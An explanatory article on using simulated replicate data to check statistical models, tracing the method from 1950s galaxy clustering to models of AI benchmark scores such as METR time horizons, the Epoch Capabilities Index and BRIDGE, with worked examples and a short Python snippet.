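# Checking statistical models of AI benchmark scores with simulated data

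## The idea of comparing data with simulations from a fitted model

A statistical model is a rule for how data could have arisen, with parameters estimated from the data. People who track AI progress rely heavily on such models. They run AI systems (AIs) on sets of test tasks called benchmarks, fit a model to the scores, and use the fit to rank the AIs or estimate how fast the newest ones are improving. But fitting software returns estimates, usually with error bars that look reasonable, even when the model doesn't suit the data.

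A predictive check tests whether the real data would be ordinary if the fitted model were true. Because the model describes how data arise, an analyst can use it to simulate data sets, called replicates, with as many AIs and tasks as the real one. The analyst then compares the real data with the replicates. If the real data have a feature that the replicates seldom or never reproduce, the model has a misfit, and the analyst knows at least roughly where it lies.

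The method owes nothing to AI. One of its first uses, and still one of the clearest, was in astronomy.

### Synthetic skies

In the early 1950s the Berkeley statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott were looking for a chance mechanism that would scatter galaxies over the sky the way telescopes show them. They used data from Lick Observatory in California, where astronomers were photographing the sky and counting the galaxies in small squares of each photographic plate. If galaxies were scattered independently and uniformly at random, these counts would follow a Poisson distribution, but they do not. Wall and Jenkins (2009), in *Surface distribution*, quote the 1953 paper in which Neyman, Scott and the astronomer C. D. Shane reported this and inferred that some factor causes "contagion", meaning that galaxies tend to be found near other galaxies.

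Neyman and Scott already had a model with contagion, which they presented in *A Theory of the Spatial Distribution of Galaxies* (1952). The model assumes that galaxies occur only in clusters, that the number of galaxies in a cluster and their positions within it are random, and that the cluster centres are scattered more or less uniformly through space.

*The 2005 Neyman Lecture* (Brillinger, 2008) describes how Neyman and Scott checked their model of galaxy clustering by simulation. The model seemed to fit reasonably well. They then used it to simulate a photographic plate, scattering cluster centres, giving each a random number of galaxies, and placing those galaxies at random distances around it. To their surprise, photographs of the real sky were much lumpier than the simulated plate. They later wrote that their simple mechanism "could not produce a distribution resembling the one we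 see".

The synthetic plate also made it fairly clear that the model needed more clustering, so they added a second stage of clustering. (The 1953 paper had found evidence of superclusters, according to *Scaling Laws in the Distribution of Galaxies*, a review of the field.) Plates simulated from the two-stage model looked much more like the sky, and a 1954 paper led by Scott printed a real plate and a synthetic one side by side.

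For Brillinger, the advantage of synthetic data is that when the simulated data don't look like the real data, the simulation suggests how to build another model. A single goodness-of-fit number gives only the size of the disagreement, so the analyst still has to guess what kind of disagreement it is.

### Synthetic series

In *Synthetic plots*, Brillinger (2014) gives that name to side-by-side displays of real and simulated data, and uses them for time series as well as maps. The time series are closer to the AI problem, since a trajectory (scores or other capability estimates in order of the AIs' release dates) is also a series.

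One of them concerns flies. In the 1950s the entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept a caged population of Australian sheep blowflies on limited food for about two years, with counts every other day. When food was plentiful the females laid many eggs, the cage filled up, food ran short and egg-laying collapsed, so the population went through booms and busts. Brillinger and colleagues modelled the probability that a fly of age $i$ survives from one count to the next as

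$$p_{i,t} = (1-\alpha_i)(1-\beta N_t)(1-\gamma N_{t-1}),$$

where $N_t$ is the number of adult flies at time $t$. The $\alpha_i$ capture the effect of age, $\beta$ the effect of crowding now, and $\gamma$ the effect of crowding one count earlier, in case hunger takes a while to kill. They estimated the parameters and simulated the series of deaths twice, with a different kind of random variation each time. Plotted under the real series, both simulations look very much like it.

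This resemblance is somewhat less impressive than it seems because, as Brillinger points out, the simulations took the real counts of newly emerged flies as an input. A good part of the boom and bust therefore came straight from the data, and only the deaths came from the model. The resemblance supports the model of deaths but provides no evidence about births. In any replicate, whatever the simulator copies from the real data will match automatically.

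For another of these series, the fitted model did not match the data. In a Swiss cloud-seeding experiment of 1957–1963, Neyman and Scott had noticed what looked like extra rain in Zurich on days when planes or generators seeded clouds in Ticino, some 120 km away. In Brillinger's model, seeding releases "rain particles" at a constant rate from 7:30 a.m. to 9:30 p.m., and each particle travels to Zurich at its own random speed. When fitted to the average rainfall by hour, the model gives a curve with a flat top, whereas the real curve has a sharp peak at about 6 p.m.

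To check whether the peak was only noise, Brillinger added the hourly fluctuations from the days without seeding to the fitted curve. The top stayed quite flat. Künsch (2008), in *Comment*, a published reply to the lecture, found the peak even more surprising because it appears in an average over 53 days of seeding. Wind speeds must have differed from day to day, and averaging peaks that fall at different hours should smear them out. The only way Künsch could see to get such a peak from a model of this type was to let the release of particles in Ticino tail off over time. Nobody settled the matter there, but the discussion had identified a specific assumption to change, where before there was only a vague sense that the fit was poor.

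Künsch adds that a few replicates are typically enough to see the differences by eye in time series or spatial data. That is surely true for a missing peak, but subtler differences require a summary statistic to compare and many more replicates.

### The Bayesian form

The simulations of flies and rain fixed the model's parameters at their estimated values. A Bayesian analysis instead uses a probability distribution over the parameters $\theta$. The analyst starts with a prior distribution $p(\theta)$, which describes how plausible each value of $\theta$ is before seeing the data $y$. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior distribution $p(\theta \mid y)$, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards.

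In 1980, George Box proposed checking a model against data simulated from the prior. Donald Rubin kept Box's framework in 1984 but simulated from the posterior instead, as Irwin Guttman had also proposed in 1967. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019), which recounts this history, calls Rubin's version more practical for diagnosing models. Box's version works poorly with vague priors, which analysts often choose on purpose. Data simulated from a vague prior vary so widely that almost any real data set looks ordinary among them.

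Strict Bayesians tended to avoid asking how often a model would produce data like those observed, because the question concerns frequencies in imaginary repetitions. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that applied Bayesians should include such questions among their tools. Andrew Gelman, then Rubin's doctoral student, came to the idea through a practical problem. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, recalls that he needed something to compare a chi-squared statistic with and got it by simulating from the posterior; Rubin pointed out the connection to the 1984 paper. Several journals rejected the resulting article before it appeared as Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*.

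The check works with the distribution of replicates $y^{\text{rep}}$ given the real data:

$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta.$$

The integral is a weighted average. Each value of $\theta$ makes some replicates likelier than others, and the posterior determines how much that value counts. In practice nobody needs to solve it, because a short loop draws from the distribution directly:

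1. Draw one set of parameter values $\theta$ from the posterior.
2. Simulate one replicate $y^{\text{rep}}$ from the model with those values.
3. Compute the same number $T$ from the replicate and from the real data, and compare the two.

The analyst repeats this many times, with a fresh $\theta$ on each pass. $T$ is the test quantity. It can be anything that one can compute in the same way from both data sets, such as the largest value, the number of ties, or the share of AIs that score below their predecessors. The predictive p-value is the probability

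$$p = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big),$$

which the analyst estimates by the share of replicates whose test quantity is at least as large as the real one.

*Comment* (2008), a discussion of Bayesian checks on hierarchical models, gives a numerical example. In a set of real elections, 12.6% switched from one party to the other. In data simulated from the fitted model, 95% of the replicates had a switching rate between 13.0% and 14.3%. Nearly every replicate had more switching than the real elections, so the predictive p-value is close to 1. With this definition, a value near 1 is as much a sign of misfit as a value near 0. But the real rate is less than half a percentage point below the interval, and somebody who only wanted a rough idea of how often seats change hands might not care about the misfit.

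Gelman interprets the p-value literally, as the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the observed data in some respect, but he prefers graphs. The p-values also require care because using the same data to fit and test the model tends to make them cluster around 1/2, as *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) explains.

The 1996 paper also allowed test quantities that depend on the parameters. For example, a natural measure of fit is the total squared distance between the data and their expected values under the model, which change with $\theta$. In that case, step 3 computes both $T(y, \theta)$ and $T(y^{\text{rep}}, \theta)$ for each draw of $\theta$, so that the real and replicated data are compared with the same expected values.

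Many analysts do as Brillinger did and simulate from the model with its parameters fixed at the best estimate $\hat\theta$, instead of drawing them from a posterior. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) treats this as the frequentist counterpart of the Bayesian check. The two kinds of replicate can differ a lot when data are scarce. Suppose an AI completes 7 of 10 tasks, and the model gives it the same chance $\theta$ of success on every task. A plug-in replicate fixes $\theta$ at 0.7, and about 1 replicate in 100 then has three successes or fewer. But ten tasks leave $\theta$ quite uncertain. If the prior treats all values alike, most of the posterior lies between about 0.4 and 0.9, and when $\theta$ is drawn from it, about 1 replicate in 16 has three successes or fewer. Plug-in replicates are quicker to make and need no prior, but they understate how much the data could vary under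 the fitted model, except for features that hardly depend on the uncertain parameters.

### Looking for failures

*The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) concludes that a model that fails a check cannot adequately generate data like the real data, but that passing shows only that the data are consistent with the model, and possibly with many other models too. Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), describe this reasoning as falsification, in which simulation works out what the model implies and the comparison can show that the data contradict it.

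A model can look right to the eye and still fail on a quantity that nobody has yet thought to compute. Neyman, Scott and Shane judged their improved simulated plate very similar in appearance to a real one. Meanwhile, other astronomers were starting to use the two-point correlation function, which measures how much more likely than chance it is to find a second galaxy at a given distance from a first. According to *Clusters versus Correlations* (1999), a history of the subject, models built on clusters plainly failed to fit the Lick counts on this measure, even with added parameters. The models assumed that all clusters have the same scale, which simplified the mathematics but turned out to be quite unrealistic.

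*Gibbs Point Process Model for Young Star Clusters in M33* (2020) compares star clusters in a nearby galaxy with simulations based on 200 posterior draws. The simulations match the density of clusters from region to region reasonably well, but differ strongly from the data in the distances between nearest neighbours. Whether the model fits well enough therefore depends on what it is used for.

Most analysts know beforehand that their model is false in some respect, so it makes little sense to try to certify it as true. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) studied how people pick the food most similar to a given one. Its model assumes that the odds between two options never depend on which other options are available. Psychologists had known since the 1970s that people violate this assumption, so simply rejecting the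 model would have told them nothing new. Corrêa and colleagues instead treat the check as a test of the model's usefulness and then estimate how large the violation is. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) similarly recommends looking for "severe tests", which are checks a model will probably fail if it would mislead on the questions the analyst cares about most.

Neyman and Scott's model described galaxies, but the data were counts that tired people made from photographs of uneven quality. When the model and data disagreed, the cause could be either a wrong description of the galaxies or errors in the counting. Charts of AI capability have the same problem, because the points on them are often estimates from a model rather than direct measurements. A time horizon, for example, is the task length at which an AI's fitted chance of success crosses 50%, with length measured as the time a skilled person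 would need. A capability index comes from a model that infers the abilities of AIs and the difficulty of benchmarks from a table of scores. Analysts then fit a trend to these estimates, so a bend in the trend may reflect a real change in the pace of progress, or it may come from the model that turned scores into points. To see how often a bend appears without any real change, an analyst can simulate scores for AIs that improve at a constant rate and put them through both fits.

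## Writing an evaluation model that can generate data

Such a simulation needs a rule for every random step between an AI's release and its point on the chart. The fitting procedures behind the best-known charts supply only some of these rules, because their designers only wanted estimates. To simulate data, an analyst has to add the missing rules, so the check tests these additions along with the original model.

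### Time horizons in two stages

The time horizon comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AIs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which turns each AI's results into a horizon and then fits a trend to the horizons.

The raw data are successes and failures. METR's current suite has 228 tasks: 66 that take a person a few seconds (such as picking out the shell script from four file names), 157 longer ones in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and 5 research problems of about eight hours each. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 79 task families among them, such as a family of crossword puzzles of different sizes. A task's human time is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by the skilled people who completed it. For the 29% of tasks without a usable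 measurement, METR relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI typically attempts each task eight times, for a total of about 1,800 runs per AI.

The first stage assumes that AI $j$ completes task $i$, with human time $T_i$, with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big[-\beta_j(\log h_j - \log T_i)\big]}.$$

This is the success curve. The probability of success is one half when $T_i$ equals $h_j$, so $h_j$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta_j$ determines how fast this probability falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success level $q$ is $h_j(1/q-1)^{1/\beta_j}$. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly one fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86.

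METR fits $h_j$ and $\beta_j$ separately for each AI by maximising

$$\sum_i w_i\big[S_{ij}\log p_{ij} + (1-S_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\big],$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the share of successful runs and $w_i$ is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four tasks that have no relatives.

The second stage is an ordinary least-squares line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date. Its slope gives the doubling time.

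The first stage is almost a simulator. Nguyen and Fithian point out that without the weights, it would be the maximum-likelihood fit of a model in which all runs are independent given the human times. To simulate from that model, one computes $p_{ij}$ for each AI and task and tosses a biased coin eight times. But METR uses weights because results within a family tend to be correlated. The weights reduce the influence of large families without specifying how strong that correlation is, which simulating the data requires.

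The first stage doesn't use release dates. This is good for the chart, because the growth in horizons then comes from the data and not from an assumption of the fit. But it is a serious gap in a simulator, because if an analyst keeps the fitted horizons and redraws only the runs, every replicate will have nearly the same trajectory as the real data, including any bends. Brillinger's simulated blowfly populations had the same problem with their booms and busts.

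The second stage has dates but no tasks or runs, and it treats each horizon as if METR had measured it exactly. The scatter around the fitted line already includes estimation error, because each horizon comes from a limited set of tasks. Joining the stages by drawing horizons around the line, generating runs from them, and refitting everything would add that error a second time, and the replicates would scatter too widely.

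Because all the AIs attempt the same tasks, some of the error is shared and doesn't appear as scatter. If the tasks happen to be easy for their length, all the horizons come out too long. Kwa and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon.

A joint model would avoid the double counting. It could include the trend as

$$\log_2 h_j = a + b\,d_j + \eta_j,$$

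where $d_j$ is the release date and $\eta_j$ covers only real differences between AIs, and estimate all of this directly from the runs.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, publishes an index that can be calculated without data on how long tasks take humans. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. The paper uses a table with a row for each AI and a column for each benchmark, where each entry is the AI's average score over the whole benchmark. The table covers 179 AIs and 38 benchmarks but contains only 1,324 scores, so about four fifths of it is empty.

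The model for the score of AI $j$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}_{jb} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_j-D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$C_j$ is the AI's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope, which is steep when the questions are all about equally hard. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but Ho and colleagues estimate the difficulties from the scores. They estimate GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's, on its high setting, at 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the model would predict scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

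The scale is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, difficulty 0 and slope 1. The published index uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anyone who refits the model to replicates has to fix the scale the same way each time, or the abilities won't be comparable between fits.

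Ho and colleagues estimate the parameters by minimising the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. This gives a predicted score for each AI on each benchmark, but it doesn't require explaining why actual scores differ from the predictions. Without a noise model, the fitted model can generate only one data set, in which every score lies exactly on its curve.

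Normal noise of equal size for every score would often push high scores above 100%, although it is the obvious candidate because plain least squares gives the maximum-likelihood estimates under that assumption. The mean squared error of the fit is 0.0098, so a typical error is about ten percentage points. With noise of that size, an AI with an expected score of 97% would score above 100% in nearly four out of ten replicates.

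Another option is to simulate each question as a weighted coin toss. This keeps scores between 0 and 100%, but it produces too little noise. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the score of an AI expected to get 50% would typically differ from that by only 3.5 points. Most of the noise in real scores must therefore have other causes, such as differences in how people ran the tests or in what the AIs are good at. A beta distribution also keeps scores between 0 and 100%, and it can be made wide enough to match the data.

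Even then, it matters whether the noise is independent from one score to the next. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude AIs scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images. Independent noise would seldom produce the same pattern in several AIs from one company.

Ho and colleagues did write a simulator, but they used it to test whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They made abilities and difficulties rise over time with normal noise and computed scores from the curve. They then gave each simulated AI scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between 5% and 95%. This tests the detection method, but checking the fitted model would require simulated tables with the same 179 AIs and the same missing scores as the real table. The evidence for normal noise is also mixed. Three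 of four statistical tests rejected it, and Ho and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation.

Like METR's first stage, the index does not use release dates. Ho and colleagues fit the trend afterwards and find that the ability of frontier AIs rises by about 0.55 units a year.

### BRIDGE

A third method combines features of the other two. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fit an item response model to individual tasks from several benchmarks:

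$$\Pr(\text{AI } j \text{ passes task } i) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j-b_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the AI's ability, $b_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_i$ measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. They then take METR's tasks, whose human times are known, and fit a straight line from difficulty to the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty goes with about 2.26 times as much human time. The line allows them to infer a human time for tasks that nobody has timed, and to convert an AI's ability into a horizon. Taking the best AI in each two-month window, they find that the horizon doubles about every six months.

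BRIDGE is the easiest of the three to simulate from because it gives each result an explicit probability and Liu and colleagues fit it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces draws from the posterior. But it can generate only one pass or fail per AI and task. Where METR reports repeated runs, Liu and colleagues count the task as passed if at least half of them succeeded. Under this rule, an AI with eight independent runs and a 60% chance of success on each would pass about 83% of the time. So the model's probabilities don't refer to single runs, and its replicates don't show how runs vary.

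Converting difficulty to human time is also a separate step. The line used for this conversion explains 81% of the variation in log human time. If a simulator places every new task exactly on the line, it omits the remaining 19%, and human time will predict success better in the replicates than in the real data. Modeling the trend over release dates is another separate step.

### What to redraw

An analyst with a complete simulator still has to choose whether to keep the real tasks and simulate new runs on them, replace the tasks, or even replace the AIs. As Gelman argued in a comment on hierarchical models, the choice depends on which part of the model one wants to check.

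Suppose an AI succeeds in all eight runs on a task whose human time equals the AI's horizon, so the success curve gives it a 50% chance on tasks of that length. This task is evidently easy for it. If its chances of success on tasks of that length are spread evenly between 0 and 1, another run on the same task will succeed with probability 0.9, and a run on a new task of the same length with probability 0.5. *New data* can mean new runs on the same tasks or runs on new tasks, and replicates of the two kinds look quite different.

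To redraw tasks, a model has to describe how they vary. METR's curve doesn't, since it gives all tasks of the same length the same probability. Nguyen and Fithian propose a model that does, in which the difficulty of task $i$ is

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $f$ converts human time into typical difficulty, $\xi_{F(i)}$ is a random amount shared by all tasks in the same family, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random amount specific to the task. The difficulty and the AI's ability determine an expected success probability. The actual probability varies randomly around this expected value for each pair of AI and task, so repeated runs of the same pair tend to agree. A simulation can redraw any level of the model while keeping the levels above it fixed.

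| Redrawn | Kept | Main assumption under test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | AIs, tasks and their difficulties | How results vary when the same AI repeats the same task |
| Tasks and runs | AIs and family effects | How much tasks of similar length differ within a family |
| Families, tasks and runs | AIs | How much families differ, and how difficulty depends on human time |
| AIs and their runs | Release dates and tasks | The shape of the trend and the scatter around it |

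A new task can keep the same human time as the task it replaces, since these models don't describe how METR chose its task lengths. The number of AIs and their release dates can also stay fixed. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* draws the same distinction between new data from existing groups and new data from new groups, and notes that even the sample size can be either fixed or random in a replication. The user's guide for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, uses the term "mixed replication" for drawing the settings that govern the groups from the posterior and then using them to draw new groups.

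Replicates that keep too many fitted values can hide a model's failure. *Robustness, model checking and latent Gaussian models* (2023) includes a time series with two sudden jumps. The model assumes that the observations follow an unobserved path, and the fitted path can follow the jumps. Replicates that keep this path can then have jumps in the same places. If the analyst redraws the path from the fitted model, the replicates show whether the model would produce such jumps by itself. The same problem arises for a trajectory of AI horizons when every AI's ability is estimated freely. The analyst then needs to draw new abilities around the trend to find out whether a steady trend could produce an apparent jump.

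Nguyen and Fithian's model has no trend, so an analyst would have to add one. It could be a straight line in ability or in log horizon. The two are equivalent only if $f$ is a straight line, so the choice between them is another assumption to check.

### Why resampling the data does not test the model

METR already generates thousands of artificial data sets to put error bars on its estimates, but it makes them by resampling the real data. This procedure, called a bootstrap, picks families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. Some families appear several times in a resample, and about 29 of the 79 typically don't appear at all. METR refits the curves to each resample and uses the spread of the results to calculate the error bars. Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 resamples.

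Resampling the tasks and runs measures how much the estimates depend on the particular ones in the data. It can't show that the curve has the wrong shape, because the resamples never come from the curve. For example, Nguyen and Fithian report that among METR's tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, success hardly depends on the time. Most resamples will have the same flat stretch, and the fitted curve will have a similar smooth slope there each time, so the error bars can be narrow even though the curve is wrong. Replicates simulated from the fitted curve would have no flat stretch, so comparing them with the real data could reveal the problem.

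A bootstrap also requires choosing which levels to resample. When METR moved its tests to new software, it compared horizons from the old and new systems on the same tasks, and all the new estimates fell within the old error bars. But METR (2026) noted that those error bars account for variation across task families and tasks as well as runs, so they overstate how much the estimates should vary when only the runs are new.

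METR's bootstrap doesn't resample the AIs either, so its interval for the doubling time leaves out one source of uncertainty. Other AIs following the same trend might have deviated from the trend line by different amounts.

The parametric bootstrap does simulate from the fitted model, so its data sets are the same as plug-in replicates. Statisticians use them to measure uncertainty, assuming the model is right, but they can also check the model by comparing the simulated data with the real data.

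### One replicate, step by step

This example uses an invented series of 14 AIs, released at even intervals over 24 months. The fitted line for the base-2 logarithm of their time horizons rises by 0.233 a month, so the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. METR estimated the same pace in January 2026 for AIs released since 2023. The scatter around the line is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so a typical AI is above or below the line by a factor of about 1.4. The line starts at 8 minutes, but the starting point doesn't affect the trend.

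To generate a plug-in replicate of this series, one computes the height of the line at each release date, draws a random deviation for each AI, adds the two, and converts the result back to minutes. In Python this takes a few lines:

```
import numpy as np
np.random.seed(42)
month = np.linspace(0, 24, 14)
line = 3 + 0.233 * month             # log2 of minutes
deviation = 0.5 * np.random.randn(14)
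horizon = 2 ** (line + deviation)    # minutes
```

| AI | Month | Line (minutes) | Deviation (doublings) | Simulated horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 8 | +0.25 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 11 | −0.07 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 15 | +0.32 | 18 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 20 | +0.76 | 33 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 26 | −0.12 | 24 |
| 6 | 9.2 | 36 | −0.12 | 33 |
| 7 | 11.1 | 48 | +0.79 | 83 |
| 8 | 12.9 | 64 | +0.38 | 84 |
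| 9 | 14.8 | 87 | −0.23 | 74 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 117 | +0.27 | 141 |
| 11 | 18.5 | 158 | −0.23 | 134 |
| 12 | 20.3 | 213 | −0.23 | 181 |
| 13 | 22.2 | 286 | +0.12 | 311 |
| 14 | 24.0 | 386 | −0.96 | 199 |

Four of the AIs have shorter horizons than their predecessors, although the line never falls. The last of the four has a shorter horizon only because of an unlucky draw, though it looks like the start of a slowdown.

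A new line fitted to this replicate rises by 0.204 a month, so the doubling time is 4.9 months. Over many replicates, about 95% of the fitted doubling times would lie between 3.7 and 5.1 months. This spread comes entirely from the scatter of the AIs, which METR's bootstrap leaves out. It is nearly as wide as METR's interval for the post-2023 trend of 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months.

To generate a posterior predictive replicate, the analyst would first draw the starting level, slope and scatter from their posterior. Fourteen points don't determine the scatter very well. With a conventional vague prior, its 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.83 doublings, so some replicates would be much smoother than this one and others much rougher.

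The replicate so far contains only horizons, so it can test only the trend. To include the tasks, the analyst would simulate runs for each AI. For example, the eighth AI has a horizon of 84 minutes. On a task that takes a person 21 minutes, a success curve with a slope of 0.86 gives this AI a 0.77 probability of success. To simulate eight runs, the analyst draws eight random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts each one below 0.77 as a success. With the same seed as before, six of the eight runs succeed. Doing this for 14 AIs and 228 tasks produces 25,536 runs, from which the analyst re-estimates the horizons and then the trend.

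In this longer version, the simulated AIs' true horizons should scatter less around the line, because estimating them adds error. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings and is independent from one AI to the next, the true horizons need a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings around the line to give a total of 0.5.

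## Choosing what to compare, by number and by eye

An analyst with a simulator can compute any number of test quantities, and many of them will match however poor the model is, because the fit has already made them match. METR's success curve is an example. At the best fit the derivatives of the weighted log-likelihood are zero, which gives two equations for each AI $j$:

$$\sum_i w_i(S_{ij}-p_{ij})=0, \qquad \sum_i w_i(S_{ij}-p_{ij})\log T_i=0.$$

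The curve always reproduces the AI's weighted success rate and the weighted average of log human time over its successes. Replicates will scatter around both values even if the curve has the wrong shape. Similarly, least squares makes the trend line's residuals average zero and have no slope against release date.

*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example using data on cockroach traps in city apartments. The simplest model assumes that every apartment has the same chance of containing at least one cockroach, so it can't be used to predict which apartments are infested. Yet a bar chart of apartments with and without cockroaches matches the model's predictions perfectly, because that proportion is its only parameter. Similarly, a model that gave an AI a 60% chance of success on every task, whether the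 task takes a few seconds or eight hours, would pass the same check if the AI's overall success rate was 60%.

A useful test quantity is one that the fit did not constrain, and it should matter for how people will use the model. For example, someone extrapolating a trend needs to know whether growth is steady, while someone comparing two AIs on the same tasks cares more about how much information eight runs contain.

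It also helps to tie each quantity to one assumption, so that a failure shows what to change. In their study of food choices, Corrêa and colleagues first found that the odds between two foods depend on the other options, contrary to the model's assumption. But a mixture of people with different tastes could produce the same result even if the assumption held for each person. They therefore built a second check to test whether the respondents all had the same tastes. The model passed it, so the other options on the list are the likelier cause.

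### A list for benchmark data

| Test quantity | Assumption it probes |
|---|---|
| Share of AI–task pairs whose runs all agree | Runs are independent, given the human time |
| Association between pairs of tasks | A single ability per AI explains why the same AIs pass both |
| Success rate within bands of human time | Success falls with task length along the fitted curve |
| Share of scores near the ceiling | Scores approach 100% as ability rises |
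| Largest jump between consecutive releases | Deviations from the trend are normal |
| Correlation of neighbouring residuals | Deviations are independent from one AI to the next |
| Slope of the later half minus slope of the earlier half | The growth rate is constant |
| Number of falls in the series | The scatter is fresh for each AI and doesn't persist |

The first quantity works best on pairs where the fitted probability of success is near 50%. If an AI has a 50% chance on a task and its runs are independent, all eight agree less than 1% of the time. With a 90% chance, they all agree 43% of the time, so agreement is only weak evidence that the runs are dependent. An analyst can restrict the count to pairs with a fitted probability between 30% and 70%, where independent runs would all agree at most 6% of the time.

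Comparing success rates within bands of human completion time can reveal a range where the rate barely changes with task length, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Fitting the model makes it match the data on only two weighted averages over all tasks, so its success rate in any one band can still differ from the observed rate. Each band should be wide enough to include several task families, or one unusual family will dominate its rate.

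Ceilings matter more for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 6% of the questions. The best AIs will level off at about 94%, but the fitted curve keeps rising towards 100%, so the replicates will contain scores of 97% or 98% that the real table lacks. A model with this fault underestimates the strongest AIs on that benchmark, because it can only fit the missing six points by lowering their estimated ability.

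### Pairs of tasks

Educational testing has used item response models for much longer than AI evaluation has, so it has a larger literature on predictive checks. Sinharay, Johnson and Stern (2006) compare several test quantities in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Item Response Theory Models* and treat the choice of quantity as an important issue in applying these checks. In an earlier report, *Simulation Studies Applying Posterior Predictive Model Checking for Assessing Fit*, Sinharay and Johnson (2003) found that odds ratios for pairs of test questions were powerful at detecting several types of misfit.

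For two tasks, let $n_{11}$ be the number of AIs that pass both, $n_{00}$ the number that fail both, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers that pass only one or only the other. The odds ratio is

$$\text{OR}=\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no association between two tasks, but an item response model predicts an association because strong AIs tend to pass both tasks and weak ones tend to fail both. Suppose 20 of 40 AIs are weak, with a 20% chance of passing each task, and the other 20 are strong, with an 80% chance. If only ability connects the tasks, the expected counts are 13.6 AIs passing both, 13.6 failing both and 6.4 in each of the mixed groups, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.5. The observed odds ratio should therefore be compared with the odds ratios in the replicates, not with 1.

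Suppose that in the real data 17 AIs pass both tasks, 17 fail both, 3 pass only the first and 3 pass only the second. The odds ratio is 32. Only about 1 replicate in 80 would have six or fewer AIs that pass one task and fail the other. Probably the two tasks both need some skill that the model doesn't include, or they are nearly the same task.

METR's 228 tasks form 25,878 pairs, and with a few dozen AIs the odds ratio of any one pair is very noisy, so it is more practical to average the logarithms of the odds ratios over all pairs within a task family, and separately over pairs from different families. Adding one half to each count avoids dividing by zero. If only the average within families is higher than in the replicates, the model lacks a family effect. If cybersecurity tasks from different families also have higher odds ratios than in the replicates, one number per AI may not be enough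 to describe ability. *Posterior Predictive Model Checking for Multidimensionality in Item Response Theory* (Levy, 2006) is a dissertation on using predictive checks for this second problem.

Odds ratios can't be computed from Epoch's table, which contains average scores rather than passes and failures. Instead, one can take the residuals (actual minus predicted scores) and correlate them between two benchmarks across all the AIs that have scores on both. The R package manual *Bayesian Rasch Analysis Using 'brms'* includes a check of this kind, called Q3. But four fifths of Epoch's table is empty, so many pairs of benchmarks will have too few AIs in common.

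Sinharay and Johnson also found the distribution of total scores somewhat useful, along with biserial correlations, which measure how closely success on one question goes with the total score. BRIDGE estimates a slope for every task, so the biserial correlations in its simulated data will probably match those in the real data. Comparing them is more informative for a model with one slope for all tasks, where the simulated and real correlations can differ more easily.

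### Growth over time

*Longitudinal item response modeling and posterior predictive checking in R and Stan*, by Scharl and Gnambs, describes item response models for measuring growth across repeated tests and several test quantities for checking those models. It applies the models to the mathematical competence of 1,371 German students between grades 5 and 7. The same students take both tests, which is an advantage over AI benchmarks. In a trajectory of AIs, each point is a different system, so the model has to separate growth from the differences between systems with only one observation of each.

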